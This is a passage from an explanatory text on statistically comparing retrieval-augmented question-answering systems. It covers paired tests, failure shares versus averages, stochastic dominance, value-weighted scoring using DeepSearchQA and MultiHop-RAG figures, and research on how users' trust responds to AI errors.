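The paired bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between the systems on any other figure, including the average. A program randomly draws as many questions as the test has, allowing repeats, and keeps both systems' scores for each question together. It calculates the difference between the systems on that draw and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the differences form the interval. If several questions share a document, the program should draw whole documents with all their questions. The bootstrap is unreliable when a test contains only a few failures, as it is for a single failure rate.

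### How much disagreement is chance

Two runs of the same system also disagree, so a two-by-two table can make two systems look more different than they are. This effect can be large. DeepSearchQA reports that the Gemini agent's fully correct rate rose from 67.2 per cent with one sample per task to 74.5 per cent with two, 81.7 per cent with four and 85.7 per cent with eight.

These are presumably pass@k figures, which count a task as solved if at least one of the samples was fully correct. If so, two runs of this agent would have different outcomes on 14.7 per cent of the tasks, twice the gain from the second sample. An evaluator who mistook the two runs for different systems might conclude that they had complementary strengths.

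The same figures show that most failures recur. If every attempt had been equally likely to fail, two attempts would have solved 89 per cent of the tasks. The correlation between attempts is about 0.67, and one task in seven remained unsolved after eight attempts. The figures don't measure how often the agent failed completely, because a list with one missing item also counts as unsolved.

Running each system twice shows how much its answers differ from one run to the next. Disagreement between systems matters only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

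### What similar averages concealed on MultiHop-RAG

The disagreement between RAG and GraphRAG varies with the type of question, so chance is unlikely to explain most of it. The counts in this table come from the published percentages.

| Question type | Questions | RAG right | GraphRAG right | Difference in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (identify something from several clues) | 816 | 92.2% | 86.9% | −43 |
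| Comparison | 856 | 57.6% | 60.6% | +26 |
| Temporal (order of events) | 583 | 30.7% | 50.6% | +116 |
| Null (the documents hold no answer) | 301 | 96.0% | 80.1% | −48 |
| All | 2,556 | 67.0% | 69.0% | +51 |

GraphRAG's lead comes from the temporal questions. With half as many of them, RAG would have scored slightly higher. The lead is therefore weak evidence of which system would work better for a company whose users ask a different mix of questions.

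The null questions, which a careful system would decline to answer, matter most for trust because a wrong reply to one usually means that the system made something up. RAG got 12 of the 301 wrong. GraphRAG got 60 wrong, five times as many, even though it had the higher average.

Han and colleagues tried to combine the two systems because at least one of them was right on 80.6 per cent of the questions. They would have had little reason to try this from the average scores alone. Using a language model to send each question to the more suitable system raised accuracy by 1.1 per cent over the better of the two, with the larger Llama 3.1 70B writing the answers. Giving the model the search results of both systems raised it by 6.4 per cent.

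Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a test around such differences in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*. The test sorts tasks into four levels, from looking up a fact to creative writing, and also measures the quality of the graph and of the search results.

### Three tests that can disagree

Researchers often compare systems with a paired t-test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The two test different hypotheses, and the difference matters most when many scores are 0 or 1.

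Suppose Systems C and D answer the same 200 questions. Both score 1 on 105 of them. On another 80, C scores 0.9 and D scores 1. On the last 15, C scores 0.8 and D scores 0. C averages 0.945 and D averages 0.925.

The paired t-test asks whether the average difference could be zero. It divides the average difference $\bar{d}$ by its standard error, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ differences:

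$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.02}{0.228/\sqrt{200}} = 1.24$$

The p-value is 0.22, so C's lead could easily be due to chance. The test doesn't require the scores to follow a normal distribution, but their average difference should approximately follow one over repeated samples. That is usually true with hundreds of questions and a fair number of failures, but it can be badly wrong when two or three failures produce most of the difference. A paired bootstrap of the average difference gives almost the same result here, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.05.

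The Wilcoxon test drops the 105 tied questions, ranks the remaining differences by size and adds up the ranks for each system. The 80 small differences get an average rank of 40.5, and the 15 large ones get an average rank of 88. A collapse is eight times as large as one of D's small gains but counts only about twice as much. D wins by 3,240 to 1,320, with a p-value of 0.0001.

| Method | What it checks | Result |
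|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test or bootstrap of the average | Whether the average difference is zero | C slightly ahead, p = 0.22 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Whether gains and losses balance after ranking by size | D ahead, p = 0.0001 |
| McNemar's test on near-zero answers | Whether both systems fail equally often | C ahead, p = 0.00006 |

All three results are correct. D is usually a little better, C fails less often, and their averages are too close to tell apart with 200 questions. An evaluator who ran only the Wilcoxon test and called D "significantly better" would mislead anyone who cared about failures. When marks can only be 0 or 1, all nonzero differences have the same size and the Wilcoxon test amounts to McNemar's.

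*Never Come Up Empty* (Lei, Noei and colleagues, 2025) reports results in which the average and the Wilcoxon test seem to differ in this way. Its system answers programming questions using earlier posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The system uses HyDE, which writes a hypothetical answer and searches for similar text. The search is adaptive, so if no post is similar enough, the system lowers the required similarity by 0.1 and searches again. For 385 questions, GPT-4o scored the answers produced with and without this search from 1 to 10.

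| Model | Average without search | Average with search | Gain | Wilcoxon p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 5.31 | 5.95 | +0.64 | 0.01 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 6.14 | 6.31 | +0.17 | 0.003 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.83 | 5.96 | +0.13 | 0.0000088 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.15 | 5.97 | −0.18 | Not significant |

The smallest gain has by far the smallest p-value. Mistral may have improved slightly on many questions and lost a lot on a few, while LLaMA may have gained a lot on relatively few questions. A t-test would give LLaMA a p-value of 0.01 only if its differences had a standard deviation of about 4.9, which is very large on a scale from 1 to 10. So either the two tests would give very different results on these data or one of the published figures is wrong. The near-zero shares with and without search would help explain the pattern.

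In another experiment, Lei and colleagues compared their system's answers with the accepted human answers to the same questions, but used the Mann–Whitney test, which is for two separate groups. It compares every answer in one group with every answer in the other, ignoring which answers belong to the same question. The mistake probably didn't change the overall result, since the p-value was below $10^{-82}$ with 5,510 questions, but it could hide a real difference in a comparison with only 50.

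### Splitting a difference into failures and quality

Question-by-question scores allow an exact split of the difference between two averages. The evaluator separates the questions on which both systems gave usable answers (above the near-zero threshold) from those on which at least one failed, and adds up the differences in each group:

$$m_C - m_D = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{\text{both usable}} (C_i - D_i) + \sum_{\text{at least one failed}} (C_i - D_i)\right]$$

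Here $C_i$ and $D_i$ are the two scores on question $i$. For Systems C and D, the first group contributes −80 × 0.1/200, or −0.04, and the second contributes 15 × 0.8/200, or +0.06. C's lead of 0.02 is a gain of 0.06 from avoiding failures minus a loss of 0.04 in the quality of the other answers. Fixing D's 15 failures would therefore raise its average by more than C's lead.

Without the individual scores, the mixture formula used for the Danish encyclopedia gives a rougher split. Dividing an average by the share of answers that were not fully incorrect gives the average of the usable answers, which on DeepSearchQA is 88.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 91.4 per cent for GPT-5 High. Gemini's lead of 3.6 points then consists of

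$$(0.872 - 0.801) \times 91.4 = 6.5$$

points from failing less often and

$$0.872 \times (88.1 - 91.4) = -2.9$$

points from lower-quality usable answers.

Despite the second number, Gemini may do no worse than GPT-5 High on the same questions. Gemini gave usable answers to about 65 more tasks, and these were probably hard ones. Suppose GPT-5 High failed on those 65 and on every task that Gemini failed on. If Gemini averaged 0.51 on the 65, the two systems would be equally good on the 720 tasks that both could answer, and the apparent difference in quality would come entirely from which tasks each system answered.

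### When two systems answer different questions

This selection problem affects any comparison of averages over answered questions, since failing on a hard question raises a system's average, as it did for System Z. System C averages 0.945 over the questions it answered, and System D averages 1.00. On the 185 questions that both answered, C averages 0.957, so about a fifth of D's apparent advantage in quality disappears when the questions are the same.

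Lei and colleagues' search for the best settings is an extreme case. They scored only the questions for which a search returned text. The best average, 7.00, came from the strictest similarity requirement, which found text for fewer than 1 per cent of the 385 questions, or at most three. With a looser requirement, the same method averaged 6.05 and found text for about 80 per cent. They sensibly preferred the looser setting. But they also averaged the scores from all nine settings into a single figure for each method, which gives a score based on at most three questions the same weight as one based on hundreds.

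Their comparison with human answers shows what leaving out the unanswered questions can do. The table combines the groups they published.

| Closest match in the collection | Questions | Average of the system's answers | Average of the accepted human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.7 | 4,215 | 5.85 | 4.78 |
| Lower similarity | 1,289 | 5.47 | 6.12 |

A system that answered only when it found a close match would appear to beat the human answers by 1.07 points. Over all the questions, the lead is only about 0.7 points, because the system did worse than people on those without a close match. Comparing the system with people only on the questions it answered is fair for those questions, but it doesn't show how they would compare on the rest.

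The ranking at the top of DeepSearchQA may have the same weakness. The Gemini agent's three published shares fit 571, 89 and 86 answers out of 864, and the widths of their margins also fit 864, not 900. For GPT-5 Pro, the total seems to be 899. If the Gemini agent's 36 missing answers were runs that crashed, a user would count them as failures. Including them would raise its fully incorrect share from 10.0 to 13.6 per cent and lower its average F1 from 81.9 to 78.6, just below GPT-5 Pro's 78.9. If the tasks themselves were faulty, it would be right to leave them out for every system.

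The safest practice is to compute the main average over all the questions, with a stated score for failures, and to compare quality separately on the questions that both systems answered. The second comparison covers only questions that were easy enough for both systems, so it can't show which system is better overall.

### What recent comparisons report

Three comparisons from 2026 of text search with network-based search, or of several network-based systems, give averages or medians but no failure shares.

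*Beyond Vector Search* (Naiff, Alves and Pinto, 2026) tested a RAG system on 22 questions about climate research in the Amazon. Contextual recall, which measures how much of the needed information the search finds, was 177 per cent higher in a version with an added network. But that version also used a different search model, longer passages and a different re-ranking model, and it gave the language model five passages instead of two, so some of the improvement may not be due to the network.

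They published box plots for each of seven judge models and took narrower boxes as a sign of reliability. A box covers only the middle half of the values, so a system could fail on a fifth of the questions without moving the lower edge of its box if the remaining scores were high enough. The median correctness score stayed below 0.40 with every judge, so better search had not yet produced mostly correct answers.

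Tuora, Galiński and colleagues (2026) used much larger tests in *UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG*. On 1,234 questions about COVID-19, their system UnWeaver averaged 0.382 and ordinary RAG averaged 0.379. They ran the evaluation five times and published the variance between runs, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.004. That variance doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The standard error from that source could be as high as 0.014 for each system, though comparing the systems question by question would reduce its effect. UnWeaver's lead of 0.003 is too small to call it the better system on this test.

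On MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, Microsoft's GraphRAG averaged 0.135, less than the 0.148 that the language model reached without documents. GraphRAG may have caused more complete failures or made many answers slightly worse. The averages are consistent with either explanation, but a developer would need a different remedy for each.

The smallest test contains the most information about failures. In *Conversation-as-Data RAG*, Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue (2026) asked three network-based systems 32 questions about a series of four meetings. A language model and a person each marked the answers 0, 1 or 2. Readers can use the published averages for six types of question to work out how many answers could have scored 0. For example, if five questions earned one point in total, exactly four answers scored 0.

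| System | Judge's average | Possible zeros by the judge | Person's average | Possible zeros by the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG | 0.75 | 9 to 19 | 1.03 | 3 to 15 |
| HippoRAG | 0.63 | 15 to 21 | 0.59 | 16 to 21 |
| CAD-RAG | 0.59 | 15 to 21 | 0.66 | 14 to 21 |

HippoRAG scored zero on nearly half the questions or more, whether the person or the judge marked the answers. By the person's marks, GraphRAG had at most 15 zeros and HippoRAG had at least 16. The judge's averages also put GraphRAG first, but they don't show which of the two systems had fewer zeros.

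Perez Tapia and colleagues report that many of HippoRAG's short answers were "None" or close to it because its search had failed. Five of the 32 questions concerned matters the meetings had left unresolved, and HippoRAG did best on these by the judge's marks, averaging 1.60 out of 2. A failed search can produce the right answer to such a question by accident. Perez Tapia and colleagues concluded that the three systems shared a real strength on these questions, since all of them averaged 1.60 by the person's marks. Checking whether HippoRAG had found the relevant passages for those five answers would show whether it shares that strength.

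## Which system is better when one fails less and the other is perfect more often?

On DeepSearchQA, GPT-5 High gave more perfect answers than Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but it also failed completely more often. Which of them is better depends on what each kind of answer is worth to the person who asked. Let $v(s)$ be the value of an answer with score $s$. The value of a system over $n$ questions is then

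$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(s_i)$$

The ordinary average values each answer at its score, $v(s) = s$. The perfect-score rate gives a perfect answer a value of 1 and any other answer 0, so an answer with one small slip counts the same as an invented one. The near-zero share gives a near-zero answer −1 and any other answer 0, which makes a barely usable answer worth as much as a perfect one. Anyone who ranks systems by one of these measures is using its values, whether or not they mean to.

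Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, traces the average to utilitarianism, in which gains for some people can make up for losses to others. The philosopher John Rawls argued instead for judging a society by how its worst-off members fare. Suppose one search engine scores 1, 0 and 0 on three queries and another scores 0.3 on each. The first has the higher average (0.33 against 0.30), but the second does better on its worst query (0.3 against 0).

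A single worst score is seldom a practical measure. In one TREC test from 2021, 83 per cent of the runs tied on it. Diaz therefore compares the worst scores first, then the next worst, and so on until two systems differ. This method moved one system from 6th place to 36th and another from 31st to 9th. In *Diversification as Risk Minimization*, Takehi, Diaz and Sakai (2025) object that a worst-case rule could make the outcome depend entirely on a need that arises once in a million searches. They instead use the mean score for the worst-served share of needs. In their tests, protecting the less common meanings of ambiguous queries such as "jaguar" cut the worst failures by up to 33 per cent and lowered average performance by as little as 2 per cent.

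The argument for equal access is stronger when each question comes from a different person, because anyone who gets a bad answer gets no other answers. When one person asks all the questions, the good answers can make up for the bad ones.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1, a partly right one $u$, and a fully wrong one $-c$. With the shares that Gupta and colleagues published, 100 answers from each system are worth

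$$\text{GPT-5 High: } 59.41 + 20.68u - 19.91c$$

$$\text{Gemini 3 Pro Preview: } 56.56 + 30.66u - 12.78c$$

GPT-5 High is therefore preferable only if

$$9.98u + 7.13c < 2.85$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a partly right answer must be worth less than 0.29 for GPT-5 High to score higher. If partly right answers are worth nothing, the penalty for a wrong answer must be less than 0.40 for GPT-5 High to score higher.

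| What the user values | $u$ | $c$ | GPT-5 High | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only perfect answers | 0 | 0 | 59.4 | 56.6 |
| Partly right answers help a little, wrong ones cost a little | 0.2 | 0.1 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| Roughly what average F1 rewards | 0.66 | 0 | 73.1 | 76.8 |
| Half credit for partly right, a full point off for wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 49.8 | 59.1 |
| Any imperfect answer does the same harm | −1 | 1 | 18.8 | 13.1 |

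For a user who checks every answer, a wrong one costs only the time spent on it, so $c$ is small and the choice depends mostly on $u$. Checking a list exposes wrong entries but not missing ones. It therefore helps to give separate values to a complete list with extra items ($u_e$) and an incomplete list ($u_p$):

$$3.33u_e + 6.65u_p + 7.13c < 2.85$$

Someone who can easily cross out the extra items might value a complete list with extras at 0.9. The first term is then 3.0, so Gemini is better even if incomplete lists are worth 0 and wrong answers carry no penalty.

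*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. For such users $c$ can be large, which seems to favour Gemini. But an incomplete list can also do harm if the user believes it is complete, for example when a pharmacist uses it to rule out dangerous drug combinations. GPT-5 High is better when an incomplete or overlong list does more than 0.43 times as much harm as a wrong answer. If every imperfect answer does the same harm, only the perfect-score rate matters.

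The harm a failure does also depends on its form. Gupta and colleagues count a reply that no answer exists as fully wrong if the question has one, but such a reply may do less harm than an invented answer. CRAG's scale makes a similar distinction by penalising only wrong answers. GPT-5 High's failures would do less harm in total than Gemini's if each did, on average, less than 64 per cent as much harm as one of Gemini's. Blunt refusals can also do harm. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites research in which they lowered satisfaction and led users to abandon the conversation.

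With half credit and a full point off for wrong answers, Gemini leads by 9.3 points, more than the margin of error of about 6.6 points for two separate samples. GPT-5 High's lead in perfect answers is within the margin of error, so even users who care only about perfect answers have little evidence for choosing it.

### When the values do not matter

Sometimes one system is better under every reasonable valuation. Suppose four systems answer ten questions each, and every answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1.

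| System | Answers at 0 | Answers at 0.5 | Answers at 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.75 |
| K | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.65 |
| L | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.75 |
| M | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.80 |

J has first-order stochastic dominance over K, because at every score its share of answers at or below that score is no larger than K's, and at some scores it is smaller. On the cumulative curves, J's never rises above K's. Everyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones should then choose J. To see why, let $a$ be the value of moving from 0 to 0.5 and $b$ the value of moving from 0.5 to 1. The value of a system is

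$$V = v(0) + a \cdot (\text{share scoring at least } 0.5) + b \cdot (\text{share scoring } 1)$$

Both of J's shares are 10 points higher than K's, so J wins whatever positive values $a$ and $b$ have.

J and L have the same average, but their curves cross. More of J's answers reach 0.5 (90 against 80 per cent), and fewer reach 1 (60 against 70 per cent). The difference in value is

$$V_J - V_L = 0.1a - 0.1b$$

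J is better if moving from the bottom of the scale to the middle is worth more than moving from the middle to the top. Risk-averse users, who value each further gain less than the one before, should all choose J over L. This relation is called second-order stochastic dominance. One system dominates another in this sense if the area under its cumulative curve, from the bottom of the scale up to any score, is never larger than the other's. Equivalently, the mean of its worst answers is at least as high as the other's for every share of answers, from the worst 1 per cent to all of them.

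Neither J nor M dominates the other. J is better only if $a$ is more than twice $b$, which means that going from a worthless answer to a half-right one must provide more than two thirds of the value of going from a worthless answer to a perfect one. Risk-averse users can disagree about whether it does.

System X, which always scores 0.8, has second-order dominance over System Y, whose answers are either perfect or worthless. System C also has second-order dominance over System D in the paired comparison, even though D was usually a little better. In the published DeepSearchQA results, Gemini 3 Pro Preview would have second-order dominance over GPT-5 High if all partly right answers scored about 0.66. GPT-5 High would then suit only users who gain more from the last step to a complete list than from the first steps. This preference is risk-seeking with respect to F1, but it is sensible when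 an incomplete list is useless.

Subtracting the standard deviation from the average to allow for risk can favour a system that never scores higher than its rival on any question and sometimes scores lower. For example, a system that always scores 0 would get 0, while one that scores 1 on a fifth of the questions and 0 on the rest would get 0.2 − 0.4, or −0.2, and rank below it.

### Dominance tests for language models

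Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, brought second-order dominance into the comparison of language models. Earlier researchers had already used first-order tests for neural networks. Since real score curves often cross somewhere, Nitsure and colleagues measure how badly a pair violates dominance. Let $Q(p)$ be $p$ times the mean of the worst share $p$ of a system's answers. The violation ratio for the claim that A dominates B is

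$$\varepsilon = \frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\, Q_B(p) - Q_A(p))^2\, dp}{\int_0^1 (Q_B(p) - Q_A(p))^2\, dp}$$

The ratio is 0 if A dominates B and 1 if B dominates A. Averaging a model's ratios against all the other models gives a score for ranking them.

They tested the dominance rankings on 12 models' answers to 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic metrics into one score per answer. Flan-T5, an open model from Google, came 6th by mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats the others. It came close to last in the dominance rankings because its worst answers were so poor. This is good evidence against counting wins but weaker evidence against the average, because a win rate ignores the size of a loss, while a very low score does reduce an average. In a second test, on toxic output from five models, the first- and second-order rankings mostly agreed.

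A relaxed test can also give a ranking that is wrong for cautious users. The ratio for the claim that M dominates J is only about 0.10, so the test would rank M higher. But M gives twice as many worthless answers as J, so a sufficiently risk-averse user would be right to choose J.

Some recent work uses the word "dominance" differently. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) calculates a "probability of dominance", the chance that one method beats all the others. For two methods, it uses the share of comparisons that the first one wins, with ties counting as half. System D wins 80 questions against System C, loses 15 and ties on 105, so its probability of dominance is 66 per cent, even though every risk-averse user should prefer C.

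### When the average is enough

The average is the right measure when value rises in proportion to the score. If a company needs 1,000 product prices and each correct one saves the same amount of work, the share of correct prices measures the total benefit, regardless of how the errors are distributed across answers. Diaz makes a similar point about commercial search, where average utility can track total revenue.

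The average can also be enough when failures do little harm and are easy to detect. A blank reply that software detects and replaces within a second does almost no harm. The average must still give partly right answers a suitable value, because a user who needs complete lists may get little from an answer with an F1 of 0.66.

If one system dominates another in either sense, its average is at least as high. But a higher average does not establish dominance. M has the highest average of the four systems above, yet it does not dominate J. Showing dominance requires the individual scores or the cumulative curves.

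The average can be even less likely than the failure share to reveal a drop in rare failures, although a common argument for the average is that figures for rare failures are noisy. With 200 questions, a failure share of 5 per cent has a standard error of 1.5 points, almost a third of the share. Halving those failures would lower the share by 2.5 points and raise the average by at most 2.5 points, but if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a larger standard error of 2.1 points. The objection about noise is stronger against the single worst score, which, as Diaz notes, is not suited to the usual methods of statistical inference.

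Reporting several figures also gives a developer more chances to pick a flattering one. Six models form 15 pairs, so comparing every pair on three figures takes 45 tests. If the models were all equally good, about two of those tests would still be significant at the 5 per cent level. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and found that claims about which model beats which hold up only when results are paired by question and corrected for the number of comparisons. Stating $u$ and $c$ before the test is another safeguard, because it combines the separate shares into one figure using values that readers can see and dispute. Reporting only the average also avoids the choice among figures, but it fixes those values implicitly.

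### How people react to failures

Failures can also make users lose trust in a system. Takehi and colleagues state that users remember failed searches more than successful ones, as Voorhees had written earlier about TREC. The works they cite are about search methods, abandoned searches and switching between search engines, so they are indirect evidence of what users remember.

Experiments on forecasting provide more direct evidence that people lose trust in a system after seeing its errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict outcomes such as the success of business students. Participants then chose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model's results, including its errors, chose the model less often, even though human errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's on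 the student task and 90 to 97 per cent larger on another. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's results. But the model's errors were ordinary inaccuracies, so the experiments do not show that a few complete failures reduce trust more than many small errors.

Other experiments support the opposite conclusion. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity* (Dietvorst and Bharti) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, which found that each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before. As a result, people accept a higher chance of very bad forecasts in exchange for a higher chance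 of very good ones, according to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* If users had the same preference in question answering, they would choose Y over X. Chicago Booth also reports that people tend to ask whether an algorithm will reach their performance goal instead of whether it will beat the alternative. The perfect-score rate is all-or-nothing in the same way, with full marks as the goal.

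How much an AI assistant's wrong answer matters depends largely on whether people find out it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an adviser, and could then change their answers. In the first four discussions, the assistant was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer.

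| How often people adopted the assistant's answer | With feedback on what was correct | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant had always been right | 67% | 38% |
| Assistant had always been wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant with the bad record was about as persuasive as the other one. Even with feedback, 61 per cent of participants in the first experiment adopted the assistant's answer to a fifth question they felt unsure about, after it had got the previous four wrong. About 40 per cent would have switched by chance. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83 versus 65 per cent), the reverse of algorithm aversion.

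These conditions were unusually favourable to deception, because Jones and colleagues told the model to argue for wrong answers as persuasively as it could, on questions that people get right only about half the time. Ordinary wrong answers may be less convincing. Still, the results are a reason not to use satisfaction or continued use to measure how often a system fails.

Surveys and smaller experiments also show mixed reactions to errors. In a survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49 per cent of participants said hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, 20 per cent reported a slight loss and 31 per cent a significant one. Some adjusted their trust to the stakes, including one who trusted the information completely when an error would not matter but only 70 to 80 per cent when it had to be right. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that distrust was about twice as common after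 hallucinations (18 per cent) as after factual errors (9 per cent).

People can trust a system less without relying on it less. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that marked the evidence for each claim reduced trust in the model, but reliance on it did not change significantly. With 26 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate change. Trust can also depend on where a correction comes from. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot that corrected its own mistake kept its credibility, while a correction from a web page or another chatbot damaged the first chatbot's credibility. Some participants' trust did not fully recover even after a self-correction.

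None of these experiments compared two assistants with the same average score, one steady and one that alternated between perfect and worthless answers. So a developer can't learn from them which of the two would keep more users.

### How failures add up for one user

A failure rate that looks low for one question can be high for a regular user. If a share $p$ of answers fails and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ questions is

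$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

At a rate of 5 per cent, someone who asks 20 questions meets at least one failure with a probability of 64 per cent.

| Failure rate | 5 questions | 20 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |

Given five tasks like those in DeepSearchQA, GPT-5 High would have a 67 per cent chance of completely failing at least one, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview would have a 50 per cent chance.

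Real failures tend to cluster by topic, so some users see far more of them than others. Suppose one user in ten works in a field where half the answers fail, and the other nine never see a failure. The overall rate is still 5 per cent, an average of one failure per user over 20 questions. But only about 10 per cent of users see any failures, and they see about ten each.

Users also miss some of the failed answers they receive. If they notice only one in five, a 5 per cent failure rate looks to them like 1 per cent. After 20 independent questions, 64 per cent of users will have received at least one failed answer, but only 18 per cent will have noticed one.
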